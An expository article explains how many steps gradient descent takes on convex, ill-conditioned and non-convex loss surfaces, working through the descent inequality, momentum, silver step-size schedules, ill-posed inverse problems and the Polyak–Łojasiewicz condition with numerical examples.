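# How many steps gradient descent takes on non-convex loss surfaces

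## What a step is, and what it means to converge

Gradient descent is a method for finding low points of a function. From a starting point, it computes the slope, moves a short way in the steepest downhill direction, and repeats. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed it in 1847, and variants of it train most neural networks today. In training, the function is a *loss*, which measures how badly a model fits its data. Its inputs are the model's parameters, and a large network has billions of them.

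The number of steps depends on the shape of the function. Gradient descent can reach the bottom of a perfectly round bowl in one step, but it may need billions on a long, narrow bowl. On some smooth functions, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Textbook theory is most complete for convex functions, which are shaped like bowls, and has more gaps for neural network losses, which are not convex.

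A loss with two parameters is easy to picture. Take the smallest network that has two layers: it multiplies its input by a number a, multiplies the result by a number b, and should return 1 when the input is 1. Half the squared error is

f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Plotting this loss as a height above the plane of all pairs (a, b) gives a loss surface. Its lowest height is zero, which it reaches everywhere on the curve ab = 1. This curve includes the points (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1), and has a mirror-image branch where both numbers are negative. *Product-Stability* (2026), a study of gradient descent with large steps, analyses losses like this one, which depend on two parameters only through their product.

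The gradient, written ∇f, is the list of the slopes of f in each parameter. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length is the steepness in that direction. Here it is (b(ab − 1), a(ab − 1)). One step of gradient descent is the update

x ← x − η∇f(x),

where x stands for all the parameters together and η, the step size or learning rate, is a positive number. From the point (1, ½), where the gradient is (−¼, −½), a step with η = 1/7 leads to about (1.036, 0.571), and the loss falls from 0.125 to 0.083. The distance covered is η times the length of the gradient, so on nearly flat ground the steps are short even though η has not changed.

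### Curvature and the descent inequality

The gradient describes the surface exactly only at the point itself. How far one can trust it depends on how quickly the slope changes, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, records this. For a function of d parameters it is a symmetric d × d matrix with d eigenvalues, each of which is the curvature of the surface in one of d perpendicular directions. Where an eigenvalue is positive the surface bends upward, and where it is negative the surface bends downward. In the two-parameter example the curvatures at the minimum (1, 1) are 2 across the valley and 0 along it. At the minimum (10, 0.1) they are about 100 and 0. The valley narrows without limit farther out along the curve. (On a bowl, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, the condition number, sets the step count.)

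The standard theory puts a ceiling on all this. A function is smooth with constant L if its gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

For a function with second derivatives, this means that no curvature, upward or downward, exceeds L in size. Garrigos and Gower (2024) prove this in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*. The two-parameter example has no such constant on the whole plane, because its curvature grows without limit. Inside a disc of radius 2 around the origin, L = 7 works, which is where the step size of 1/7 came from.

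With L in hand, one can work out what a step is sure to achieve. Write g for the gradient at the starting point. If the slope stayed the same throughout the step, the loss would fall by η‖g‖². But the slope changes on the way, by at most L times the distance covered so far, and summing that worst case over the step gives back at most ½Lη²‖g‖². So

f(x − ηg) ≤ f(x) − η‖g‖² + ½Lη²‖g‖².

The gain grows in proportion to η and the possible damage in proportion to η², so the guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/L, where it becomes

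f(x − g/L) ≤ f(x) − ‖g‖²/(2L).

This is the descent inequality, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) call the gradient descent lemma in *Mathematics of Data Science*. The derivation does not require convexity. The guarantee weakens as η moves away from 1/L and vanishes at 2/L. However, neural networks often train at or beyond the corresponding limit for the local curvature, a regime that *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) and *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) examine.

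In the worked step above, the inequality guarantees a fall of at least 0.022, and the actual fall was 0.042. The guarantee is smaller because it allows for curvature as high as L = 7 along the step. The curvature reaches 7 only at two opposite points on the rim of the disc, (√2, −√2) and (−√2, √2), and the step was far from both.

The descent inequality guarantees that each step lowers the loss by at least an amount that grows with the gradient norm. To bound the number of steps, one then needs only a lower bound on the gradient norm, and the standard rates differ mainly in the lower bound they assume.

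Without further assumptions, each step lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2L) until the method finds a gradient of length ε or less. If the starting loss is Δ above its lowest value, the method can take at most 2LΔ/ε² such steps.

Convexity gives a better lower bound on the slope. A convex surface never dips below its tangent planes, so a point at height h above the minimum and distance D from it must have a slope of at least h/D. Each step then reduces the height by at least h²/(2LD²), an amount that shrinks as h does. Garrigos and Gower use this to show that the height is at most 2LD²/t after t steps, and a more careful argument lowers the constant from 2 to ½. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition gives a still stronger bound. It requires the squared slope to be at least proportional to the height, so each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining height.

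### Stationary points, and three meanings of "converge"

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. A convex function has no negative curvature, and any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum. The two-parameter example is not convex. Its loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at the origin, halfway between them, so the segment joining those two points on the surface passes below it.

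Points with zero gradient are called stationary, and a non-convex surface can have several kinds. A stationary point is a local minimum if no nearby point is lower, a local maximum if no nearby point is higher, and a saddle point otherwise. A saddle is strict if at least one curvature there is negative. The origin in the example is a strict saddle with curvatures 1 and −1. The surface rises towards (1, −1) and falls towards (1, 1). The function x³ has a saddle at zero, since it is lower to the left and higher to the right, but the saddle is not strict because the curvature there is zero.

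On such surfaces "gradient descent converges" can mean three different things, and the step counts are far apart.

The weakest goal is to reach an ε-stationary point, where the gradient's length is at most ε. The step count is the 2LΔ/ε² derived above, which does not include the number of parameters, though there may be a billion of them. But the loss can still be high where the gradient is small, even for a convex function. Bandeira and colleagues give the example f(x) = ε log(1 + eˣ), which is convex and has a slope that never exceeds ε. With ε = 0.001, the point x = 1,000,000 has a slope of only 0.001 and a loss of about 1,000, although other points have a loss arbitrarily close to zero.

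A local minimum is a more demanding goal than a small gradient. If the two-parameter example starts at (1, −1), symmetry keeps the two parameters exactly opposite at every step, so the path runs straight into the saddle at the origin. The gradient shrinks to zero and the loss settles at ½, although its minimum is zero. Even a tiny sideways push would have sent the path away from the saddle. Telling saddles from local minima is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, therefore aim instead for a point where the gradient is at most ε and no curvature is below −√(ρε), where ρ limits how fast the Hessian can change. This rules out strict saddles with appreciable downward curvature but not cases like x³. They proved that gradient descent with occasional small random pushes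 reaches such a point in about 1/ε² steps, the same as for a small gradient apart from factors that grow with powers of the logarithm of the dimension.

Reaching the lowest loss can take far more steps. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, considered functions that are smooth everywhere and bowl-shaped outside a region of radius R. The number of small balls that fit inside that region grows exponentially with the dimension d, and the minimum can be hidden in any one of them. A method that examines the function point by point gets no sign of the minimum until it examines a point inside the right ball. It therefore needs at least on the order of (LR²/ε)^(d/2) steps to get within ε of the lowest loss. With LR²/ε equal to 100 and 20 parameters, that expression is 10²⁰.

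### What a bound claims

An upper bound means that one method, such as gradient descent with step size 1/L, needs at most a certain number of steps on every function in a class. A lower bound means that for every method of a given kind, some function in the class, which may differ from method to method, requires at least a certain number of steps.

The definitions of a step and of convergence both depend on fixing in advance the class of problems and the information a method may use. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) show why in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of the work of the optimisation theorist Yurii Nesterov. If the function is the squared distance to a fixed point, an "algorithm" that always outputs that point needs zero steps. To exclude such tricks, Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin treated the function as a black box. A method may submit a point and receive the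 value and derivatives there, and its work is measured by the number of points it submits. The class must also limit how far from the solution a method starts, since otherwise that distance could be arbitrarily large and no finite bound would hold.

*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proves that every black-box method, even a randomised one that receives all higher derivatives, needs at least a constant times LΔ/ε² steps to reach a gradient of norm at most ε on some function that is smooth with constant L and whose starting value is at most Δ above its lowest value. Gradient descent needs at most a constant times that many steps, so it is the best possible method for this class, up to a constant factor.

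This worst-case bound describes the slowest functions in the class, so it doesn't predict the number of steps on any particular function. The hard functions in the proof are artificial, and their dimension grows as ε shrinks. The same class contains the bowl ½L‖x‖², which gradient descent minimizes exactly in one step of size 1/L. The bound also doesn't apply to methods that use more information than the black box provides. Gasnikov and colleagues recall that by the early 2000s, interior-point methods, which use the problem's known formula, were generally beating the "unimprovable" black-box methods on problems where both could be used.

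The typical number of steps can sometimes be predicted. In *Halting Time is Predictable for Large Models*, Paquette, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2020) analysed gradient descent on large least-squares problems with random data. As the problems grow, the number of steps to a given accuracy settles on a single value, which is the same for many data distributions and can be well below the worst case. In their noiseless problems with as many unknowns as data points, where the smallest curvatures tend to zero, the worst-case bound on the squared gradient falls as 1/k² after k steps, while the typical squared gradient falls as 1/k^2.5. Ignoring constants, a millionfold reduction takes 1,000 steps by the first formula and about 250 by the second. The proof relies heavily on the loss being quadratic, and there is no comparably general theory of the typical case for non-convex surfaces.

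Running time is the number of steps multiplied by the time needed to compute each gradient, which is modest for gradient descent. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, called backpropagation in deep learning, computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the calculation of the loss. Computing the whole gradient takes less than six times as much computation as the loss itself, and typically two to three times as much, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015); *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the usual figure as four to five. This multiple doesn't depend on the number of parameters, though the backward pass does need memory for intermediate results.

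Comparing step counts can mislead when methods need different amounts of computation per step. A version of Newton's method finds a small gradient in about 1/ε^1.5 steps instead of 1/ε², but it uses the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a million parameters. Stochastic gradient descent needs less computation per step but more steps. It estimates the gradient from a small random batch of the data, and Jin and colleagues list its bound as about 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants, that is 100 million small-batch steps against 10,000 steps on the full data set. Going by these bounds, stochastic gradient descent needs less total computation once the data set is more than 10,000 times the size of a batch.

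## The quadratic bowl, from one step to billions

On a constant surface, the gradient is zero and every point is already a minimum, so gradient descent needs no steps. On a round bowl, f(x) = ½L‖x − x*‖², it needs one step if the step size is 1/L. The bowl has the same curvature L in every direction and its minimum at x*. The gradient at x is L(x − x*), so a step of size 1/L subtracts x − x* and lands on x*. This holds for any starting point and any number of parameters.

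Most bowls are longer in some directions than in others. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear model, produces bowls of this kind. Its loss is f(w) = ½‖y − Xw‖², where each row of the matrix X holds the inputs for one data point, y lists the values to predict, and w lists the model's weights. The Hessian XᵀX is the same at every w, and its eigenvectors are the perpendicular axes of the bowl. Let x₁, …, x_d be the distances from the minimum along these axes and λ₁, …, λ_d the curvatures. Apart from a constant, the loss is then

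½(λ₁x₁² + … + λ_d x_d²).

The slope along axis i is λᵢxᵢ, so one step of gradient descent changes each coordinate by

xᵢ ← (1 − ηλᵢ)xᵢ.

No coordinate affects any other. After t steps, coordinate i is (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ times its starting value. The step count on a quadratic follows from this formula.

### The stability limit and the condition number

The multiplier 1 − ηλ lies strictly between −1 and 1 only if η is below 2/λ. With a larger η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. All the axes share one step size, and the steepest has curvature L, so η must stay below 2/L. Every coordinate then shrinks, but those along flat axes may shrink very slowly.

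Bandeira and colleagues set an exercise on the narrow valley 10x² + y², whose curvatures are 20 and 2, so the limit on η is 0.1. The number of steps from (1, 1) until the gradient's length is at most 0.0001 depends on η as follows.

| Step size η | Multiplier for x | Multiplier for y | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 491 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.9 | 94 |
| 1/11 | −0.82 | 0.82 | 61 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.8 | never |

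At η = 0.1, the x coordinate alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The best fixed step size, 1/11, is only 9 percent below this limit.

The condition number κ = L/μ, where μ is the smallest curvature, measures how far the bowl is from round. With η = 1/L, the steepest coordinate reaches zero in one step, while the flattest keeps a fraction 1 − 1/κ of its value at each step. Since (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ is close to e^(−t/κ), shrinking the distance to the minimum to a fraction ε of its starting value takes about κ ln(1/ε) steps. For κ = 100 and a 100-fold reduction, that is about 460 steps. Each further factor of ten takes the same number of steps. This is called linear convergence.

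A larger step size halves the count. At η = 2/(L + μ), the steepest and flattest multipliers have the same size, (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), with opposite signs, and the 100-fold reduction takes about 230 steps. No fixed step size can do better (Jeong and Hong, 2026, *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent*), because with any other choice either the steepest or the flattest coordinate shrinks more slowly. The same rate holds for every strongly convex function whose curvature stays between μ and L everywhere (Guille-Escuret, Goujaud and colleagues, 2020, *A Study of Condition Numbers for First-Order Optimization*).

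These counts are for the distance to the minimum. The loss depends on the square of the distance, so it takes about half as many steps to fall 100-fold as the distance does. The loss also tends to fall quickly at first and then slowly. For example, if two coordinates have curvatures 1 and 0.01 and both start at 1, one step of size 1 brings the steep coordinate to 0, and the loss drops from 0.505 to 0.0049. The next 100-fold drop takes about 230 steps, because only the flat coordinate is left.

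An axis with zero curvature doesn't slow gradient descent, because the loss doesn't change along it. Garrigos and Gower show that for least squares, the smallest nonzero curvature can take the place of μ. That curvature is the loss's PL constant, which the next section uses on non-convex surfaces. Gradient descent is slow when the smallest nonzero curvature is tiny.

### Momentum

Plain gradient descent uses only the gradient at the current point. The heavy-ball method, which Boris Polyak introduced in 1964, also repeats a fraction β of the previous step:

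x_(t+1) = x_t − η∇f(x_t) + β(x_t − x_(t−1)).

In a flat direction, successive gradients point the same way, so the steps grow to 1/(1 − β) times the length the gradient alone would give. In a steep direction, the gradients alternate in sign and the momentum term partly cancels each new gradient step, which raises the limit on η from 2/L to 2(1 + β)/L. The best settings for a quadratic are η = 4/(√L + √μ)² and β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))². For κ = 100, this gives η = 3.3/L and β = 0.67, so the effective step size in the flat direction is 10/L. In general it is √κ/L.

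The error then shrinks in the long run by a factor of (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) per step, which is 9/11 for κ = 100. At that rate a 100-fold reduction takes about 23 steps, plus a few more while the speed builds up. The step count grows as √κ log(1/ε) instead of κ log(1/ε), and the only extra requirement is storing the previous point. Nemirovski and Yudin proved that no method that uses only values and gradients can improve on this order for all strongly convex functions when κ and the dimension are large.

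Momentum's best settings depend on μ, the smallest eigenvalue, and Liu and Belkin (2018), in *Parametrized Accelerated Methods, Free of Condition Number*, point out that estimating it can take as much computation as inverting the matrix. They also proved that the common momentum methods still converge on quadratics when the assumed κ is wrong. Another difficulty is that the heavy-ball analysis depends on the surface being quadratic. Guille-Escuret and colleagues recall a one-dimensional convex function, pieced together from parabolas, on which heavy ball with these settings never reaches the minimum from some starting points, although gradient descent slowly does. Yurii Nesterov's accelerated method of 1983, which takes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current one, needs on the order of √κ steps on all strongly convex functions.

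### Newton's method as a change of coordinates

The condition number depends on the coordinates as well as on the problem. If one input of a linear model is a length, recording it in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its values by 1,000 and the curvature along its weight by 1,000,000. The best predictions are the same in either unit, but gradient descent may need far more steps with one than the other.

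One can therefore look for coordinates in which the bowl is round. On the axes of the bowl, set zᵢ = √λᵢ xᵢ. The loss becomes ½(z₁² + … + z_d²), whose curvature is 1 in every direction, and one gradient step of size 1 reaches the minimum. Translated back into the original coordinates, that step is

x ← x − H⁻¹∇f(x),

where H is the Hessian. This is Newton's method. Along each axis it divides the slope by the curvature, so it takes long steps where the bowl is flat and short ones where it is steep. On a quadratic bowl it needs one step whatever κ is.

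On other surfaces the Hessian varies, so Newton's method has to recompute it at each step. Close to a solution, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step, as Bandeira and colleagues note. But each step requires solving for H⁻¹∇f. With a general method, that takes a number of operations proportional to d³, which is 10¹⁸ for a million parameters. Preconditioning replaces H with a matrix that is easier to invert, but this only partly evens out the curvatures. The section on language models covers the versions used for neural networks.

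### What a varying step size can gain

There is a way to speed up gradient descent without memory or matrices. If the step size changes from step to step, a coordinate with curvature λ ends up multiplied by the product

(1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_nλ),

and some individual factors can be large as long as the product is small.

The valley 10x² + y² is a simple example of this. A step of size 1/20 sets x to zero, and a step of size 1/2 then sets y to zero, so gradient descent reaches the minimum exactly in two steps. The second step is five times the stability limit and multiplies x by −9, so it is safe only because x is already zero.

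When there are many curvatures between μ and L, no short schedule can cancel them all. In 1953 David Young worked out the schedule that makes the product as small as possible for the worst curvature in that range. As Altschuler and Parrilo (2026) explain in *Stepsize Hedging*, the product is a polynomial in λ, the best one is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, and the step sizes are the inverses of its roots. For κ = 10 and four steps, they are about 1.04/L, 1.38/L, 2.65/L and 7.45/L. These steps shrink the error at least 6.9-fold, while four steps of the best fixed size guarantee only a 2.2-fold reduction. For κ = 100, 27 Chebyshev steps guarantee a 100-fold reduction, the fewest for any schedule chosen in advance. The order of the steps does not matter in exact arithmetic, but a bad order lets rounding errors grow.

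This argument fails on convex functions that are not quadratic, because their curvature can change along the path. Chebyshev steps can even diverge on them. *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (Ye and Liu, 2026) describes two simple functions that make choosing a step size difficult, because any fixed step size does badly on one of them. On the parabola ½x², a step size above 2 overshoots the minimum and ends up farther from it. The Huber function is a parabola near its minimum and a straight slope farther out, where short steps make little progress.

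But a convex function cannot switch freely between the two kinds of difficulty, so a mixture of short and long steps can beat any fixed size. Jason Altschuler first proved this in a 2018 master's thesis. For functions with curvature between 1 and 4, the best fixed step size, 2/5, multiplies the distance to the minimum by at worst 0.6 per step, or 0.36 over two steps. Alternating between steps of 1/3 and 1/2 lowers the worst-case factor over two steps to 1/3.

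Altschuler and Pablo Parrilo extended the idea to schedules of any length with what they called the silver schedule, after the silver ratio ρ = 1 + √2. To build a longer schedule, one takes two copies of a shorter one and puts a larger step between them. In units of 1/L, the version for convex functions without a lower limit on curvature begins

1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41, 6.83, …

Some steps may raise the loss, so the usual proof, which adds up the guaranteed decrease at each step, does not work. Altschuler and Parrilo instead bound the progress over blocks of steps. With the version for strongly convex functions, the step count grows as κ^0.786 log(1/ε), where 0.786 ≈ log_ρ 2. Without constants and the log(1/ε) factor, the orders compare as follows.

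| κ | Fixed step size: κ | Silver schedule: κ^0.786 | Nesterov's momentum: √κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 52,000 | 1,000 |

In 2026, mathematicians settled how much further step sizes alone can go. Ye and Liu proved that, on smooth convex functions, no preset schedule of non-negative steps has a better exponent than the silver schedule. A companion paper, Liu and Ye (2026), *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent: The Strongly Convex Case*, did the same for strongly convex functions. Both left a small gap, which Jeong and Hong closed in November by proving that the silver schedule is within a constant factor of the best possible in both settings, even when schedules can include negative steps, which move uphill.

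These lower bounds apply to gradient descent without momentum, using step-size schedules that do not depend on the gradients. The silver schedule for convex functions also requires choosing the number of steps n in advance. The height above the minimum then falls as 1/n^1.27, compared with 1/n for a fixed step size. Ye and Liu showed that the best exponent is about 1.12 for a single infinite schedule that must perform well at every stopping time.

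When a loss is not exactly quadratic, κ can greatly overstate how hard it is to minimize. Guille-Escuret and colleagues bend the parabola x² sharply over a tiny interval just beyond x = 1. If the interval is one millionth wide, the largest curvature there can be 2,002 while the smallest stays at 2, so κ is about 1,000. The textbook step size 2/(L + μ) then needs about 2,300 steps to get from 1 to 0.01. A step size of ½, which suits the original parabola, reaches the minimum in at most two steps from any starting point.

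### When the smallest curvature tends to zero

Some problems have no smallest positive curvature. One example is the backward heat equation, where the goal is to recover the temperature around a thin metal ring at time 0 from measurements at time T. Any temperature pattern is a sum of waves, where wave k has k crests around the ring. Heat flows from crests to troughs and evens out narrow waves sooner because their crests and troughs are closer together. In suitable units, wave k is multiplied by exp(−k²T), as *Convergence Rates for Exponentially Ill-Posed Inverse Problems with Impulsive Noise* (2015) derives.

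Least squares recovers the earlier temperature by adjusting a guess until the later temperature it predicts matches the measurements. The loss is a quadratic bowl with an axis for each wave, and the curvature along that axis is exp(−2k²T), the square of that wave's shrinking factor. The largest curvature is 1, for the average temperature, which heat flow leaves unchanged. The numbers below are for T = 0.1 and η = 1.

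| Wave k | Fraction left at time T | Steps to cut the error tenfold | Factor by which exact recovery multiplies measurement errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 13 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.082 | about 340 | 12 |
| 7 | 0.0074 | about 41,500 | 130 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | about 1.1 billion | 22,000 |

Gradient descent takes about three million times as many steps to recover wave 10 as wave 5, though the detail is only twice as fine. Momentum reduces the number of steps, but not enough to make much finer detail practical to recover. When tuned for waves up to 10, it cuts the error tenfold in about 25,000 steps. Its step count grows in proportion to √κ, which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for waves up to 20.

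Including finer waves brings the smallest curvature closer to zero, and κ grows without limit. Such a problem is ill-posed, meaning that tiny changes in the measurements can change the solution by any amount. *On iterative methods for solving ill-posed problems modeled by PDE's* (2020) describes sequences of measurements that shrink to zero while the corresponding solutions do not. On the ring, a ripple with ten crests and a height of only 0.000045 at time T corresponds to a wave of height 1 at time 0. Small errors in the fine waves "can blow up and completely destroy the solution" (*A new stability results for the backward heat equation*, 2009). Mathematicians grade such problems by how fast the shrinking factors fall, and *Maximum a posteriori testing in statistical inverse problems* (2024) classes this one as severely ill-posed because its factors fall exponentially. Taking a derivative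 of noisy data is a milder ill-posed problem.

### Stopping early when the data are noisy

With real measurements, the billion steps would make the answer worse. Gradient descent on a least-squares problem is also called the Landweber method, especially for inverse problems like this one. If it starts from a guess of zero, after t steps it has recovered a fraction 1 − (1 − λ)ᵗ of each wave, where λ is the wave's curvature. It also adds the same fraction of the measurement error to the answer, multiplied by the factor in the last column of the table.

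Suppose every wave has a height of 1 at time 0 and each measurement is off by 0.01. After 340 steps, gradient descent has recovered 90 percent of wave 5, with an error of about 0.11 from the measurement. It has hardly begun to recover wave 10, where the measurement has added an error of only 0.00015. After about 2.2 million steps, that error has grown to 1, as large as the wave, while the method has recovered less than half a percent of the wave. After 1.1 billion steps, the error is about 200. The loss falls at every step because the method fits the measurement errors more and more closely.

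In this example, exact recovery gives an error smaller than the wave itself only up to wave 6. Cutting the remaining error in wave 6 tenfold takes about 3,000 steps, so it makes sense to stop in the low thousands. The number of steps acts as a filter, because after t steps gradient descent has mostly recovered the waves with curvature well above 1/t and has left those well below 1/t near zero. Slow convergence in the flat directions is a drawback when the data are exact, but here it keeps out the noise. Momentum reaches the same point in fewer steps but also lets the noise in sooner.

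In practice one does not know the heights of the waves but may know the size of the measurement errors. The discrepancy principle therefore stops the iteration as soon as the prediction matches the measurements about as closely as their accuracy allows. *Mean value methods for solving the heat equation backwards in time* (2020) uses a generalised version to analyse an iterative method for the backward heat equation.

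Ridge regularisation, or Tikhonov regularisation, changes the bowl instead, by adding (α/2)‖x‖² to the loss, where α is a small positive number. This raises every curvature by α and, as Garrigos and Gower point out, makes any convex loss strongly convex. With α = 1/340, the condition number of the ring problem falls from infinity to 341, and a minimum exists for any measurements. However, the minimum moves, because each recovered wave with curvature λ is multiplied by λ/(λ + α). Waves with curvature well below α almost disappear, much as they do after 340 steps without the extra term.

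### Smooth kernels

Machine learning problems can be nearly as badly conditioned. A kernel method, for example, predicts the value at a new point by comparing it with the training points. The kernel is the function that measures similarity, often the Gaussian exp(−r²/2) for two points at distance r. In a standard form of the problem, the curvatures of the loss are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between training points.

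For two points at distance 0.1, the similarity is 0.995. The eigenvalues are 1.995 and 0.005, so κ is about 400. At distance 0.01, κ is about 40,000. The small eigenvalue corresponds to the difference between the two points, and it is small because a smooth kernel gives nearby points nearly the same values. Adding more points creates finer patterns of differences, which have even smaller eigenvalues. Liu and Belkin, citing earlier work, report that κ for smooth kernels grows nearly exponentially with the number of data points. We can expect this from the heat equation, because heat flow along a line is the same as blurring with a Gaussian.

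### Slow without being non-convex

All the surfaces in this section are convex, so gradient descent has nowhere to get stuck above the lowest loss. It may still need a billion steps, purely because the curvature differs between directions.

Gradient descent can be fast on a non-convex surface. On the non-convex loss ½(ab − 1)² from the first section, gradient descent starting at (1, ½) with a step size of 1/7 brings ab from 0.5 to 0.96 in nine steps. A surface can be ill-conditioned, non-convex, both or neither, and either property alone can slow gradient descent.

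## Non-convex surfaces on which gradient descent is still fast

Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, each step of size 1/L removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining height, whether or not the surface is convex. Write f* for the lowest value of f. The function satisfies the condition if some positive number μ gives

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*) at every point x.

Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition in 1963, Polyak in Russian and Łojasiewicz in French. In *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2016), Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt brought it into wide use in machine learning. They had been looking for the simplest proof that gradient descent converges linearly on least squares.

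In this three-line proof, g is the gradient at x. The first line is the descent inequality, the second uses the PL condition to replace ‖g‖², and the third collects terms.

f(x − g/L) − f* ≤ f(x) − f* − ‖g‖²/(2L)

≤ f(x) − f* − (μ/L)(f(x) − f*)

= (1 − μ/L)(f(x) − f*).

Each step therefore reduces the remaining height by at least a fraction 1/κ, where κ = L/μ. Reaching a fraction ε of the starting height takes at most about κ ln(1/ε) steps, a bound of the same form as on a bowl.

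### How loose the rate can be

The standard one-dimensional example is f(x) = x² + 3 sin²x. Its curvature, 2 + 6 cos 2x, ranges from −4 to 8, so the function is not convex and L = 8. Karimi and colleagues give μ = 1/32, so κ = 256. The theorem then guarantees a 100-fold drop in height within about 1,180 steps, but gradient descent with step size 1/8 takes eight steps from x = 3.

| Step | x | Height | Share of height removed by the step |
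|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9.06 | |
| 1 | 2.355 | 7.05 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.141 | 6.71 | 5% |
| 3 | 1.947 | 6.39 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.716 | 5.88 | 8% |
| 5 | 1.394 | 4.85 | 18% |
| 6 | 0.916 | 2.73 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.325 | 0.41 | 85% |
| 8 | 0.017 | 0.0011 | 99.7% |

The gap comes partly from the constant and partly from the proof. The value μ = 1/32 is valid, but the best possible value is about 0.175, which lowers the guarantee to about 210 steps. *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* (Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani, 2022) proves a smaller factor per step, (2L − 2μ)/(2L + μ), which lowers the guarantee to about 140 steps with the same μ.

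The rest of the gap remains because μ is set by the worst point on the surface, near x = 2.2, where the slope is only 1.55 at a height of 6.8. The theorem applies the rate at that point to every step, but gradient descent crosses the flat stretch in about three steps. Near the minimum the function is almost exactly 4x², on which a step size of 1/8 reaches the minimum in one step.

### What the condition excludes and what it allows

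At a stationary point the left side of the PL inequality is zero, so the height must be zero too. A PL function therefore has no saddles or local maxima, and no local minima above the lowest value. The loss ½(ab − 1)² from the first section does not satisfy the inequality because it has a saddle at the origin.

The proof, however, uses the inequality only at points that gradient descent visits. Here, half the squared slope is a² + b² times the loss. Wherever ab is at least ½, a² + b² is at least 1, so the inequality holds with μ = 1. The run from (1, ½) with step size 1/7 stays inside this region, so the loss must fall by at least a seventh at each step. Over nine steps that guarantees a fourfold drop, and the actual drop is about 175-fold.

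The minima of a PL function can lie along a curve. Ben Nejma (2025), in *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity*, gives the family (y − g(x))², where g is any function with two continuous derivatives. With g(x) = sin x, the minima form a wavy valley. The function is not convex, since its value is 0 at (0, 0) and (π, 0) but 1 halfway between them. Half the squared slope is 2(1 + cos²x) times the function's value, so μ = 2. Where y is within 1 of sin x, the curvature is at most 4.5 in size, so κ is at most 2.25, and eight steps from any start in that strip are enough to reduce the function's value 100-fold. The curvature along the valley is zero at the floor, but gradient descent does not have to move along the valley because it stops wherever it meets the curve.

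PL also limits how far gradient descent has to travel. The slope at height h is at least √(2μh), so a path that continuously follows the steepest descent from there reaches a minimum within a length of √(2h/μ). *Lectures on optimization* (2026) uses such a path to show that PL implies *quadratic growth*, which means the height is at least μ/2 times the squared distance to the nearest minimum.

Such a path can still begin by leading away from the minimum. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective, describe a "toilet flush" function, which in polar coordinates is

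r²(1 + ½ sin(θ − 10 ln r)).

The surface's only minimum is at the origin. At a point near (0.98, −0.20), the direction of steepest descent points almost directly away from the origin. The floor of the surface is a spiral channel that gets about 47 percent closer to the origin with each turn. The path along the channel is about ten times as long as the straight line to the origin, so its slope is about a tenth of the slope of a direct descent. Squaring that slope gives a μ of about 0.01, and κ is about 5,000. The length bound √(2h/μ) also comes to about ten times the straight-line distance, so it is almost exact here.

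Quadratic growth alone does not ensure fast convergence. The retrospective gives a function of one variable with slope x(x − 2)²/(x² + 1). It has quadratic growth and its only minimum is at zero, but its slope is also zero at x = 2, where the function's value is 0.84. Gradient descent that starts at x = 3 with a small step size slows down as it approaches 2 and never passes it. The *error bound*, an older condition, requires the slope to be at least proportional to the distance from the nearest minimum. For functions with a finite L, it is equivalent to PL.

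### No weaker condition, and no faster method

Abbaszadehpeivasti and colleagues proved that PL is necessary as well as sufficient for linear convergence. Suppose that a step of size 1/L, from any point no higher than the start, removes at least a fraction q of the height above the minimum. The slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the step can lower the loss by at most 3‖g‖²/(2L). The height is therefore at most 3‖g‖²/(2Lq), which is the PL inequality with μ = qL/3. Any other assumption that guarantees linear convergence from every point in that region must imply PL there.

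Yue, Fang and Lin (2022), in *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions*, proved that any method that uses only gradients needs at least on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps on some PL function. Plain gradient descent is therefore optimal for PL functions as a class, up to a constant factor, and momentum cannot guarantee the √κ step count that it achieves on strongly convex functions.

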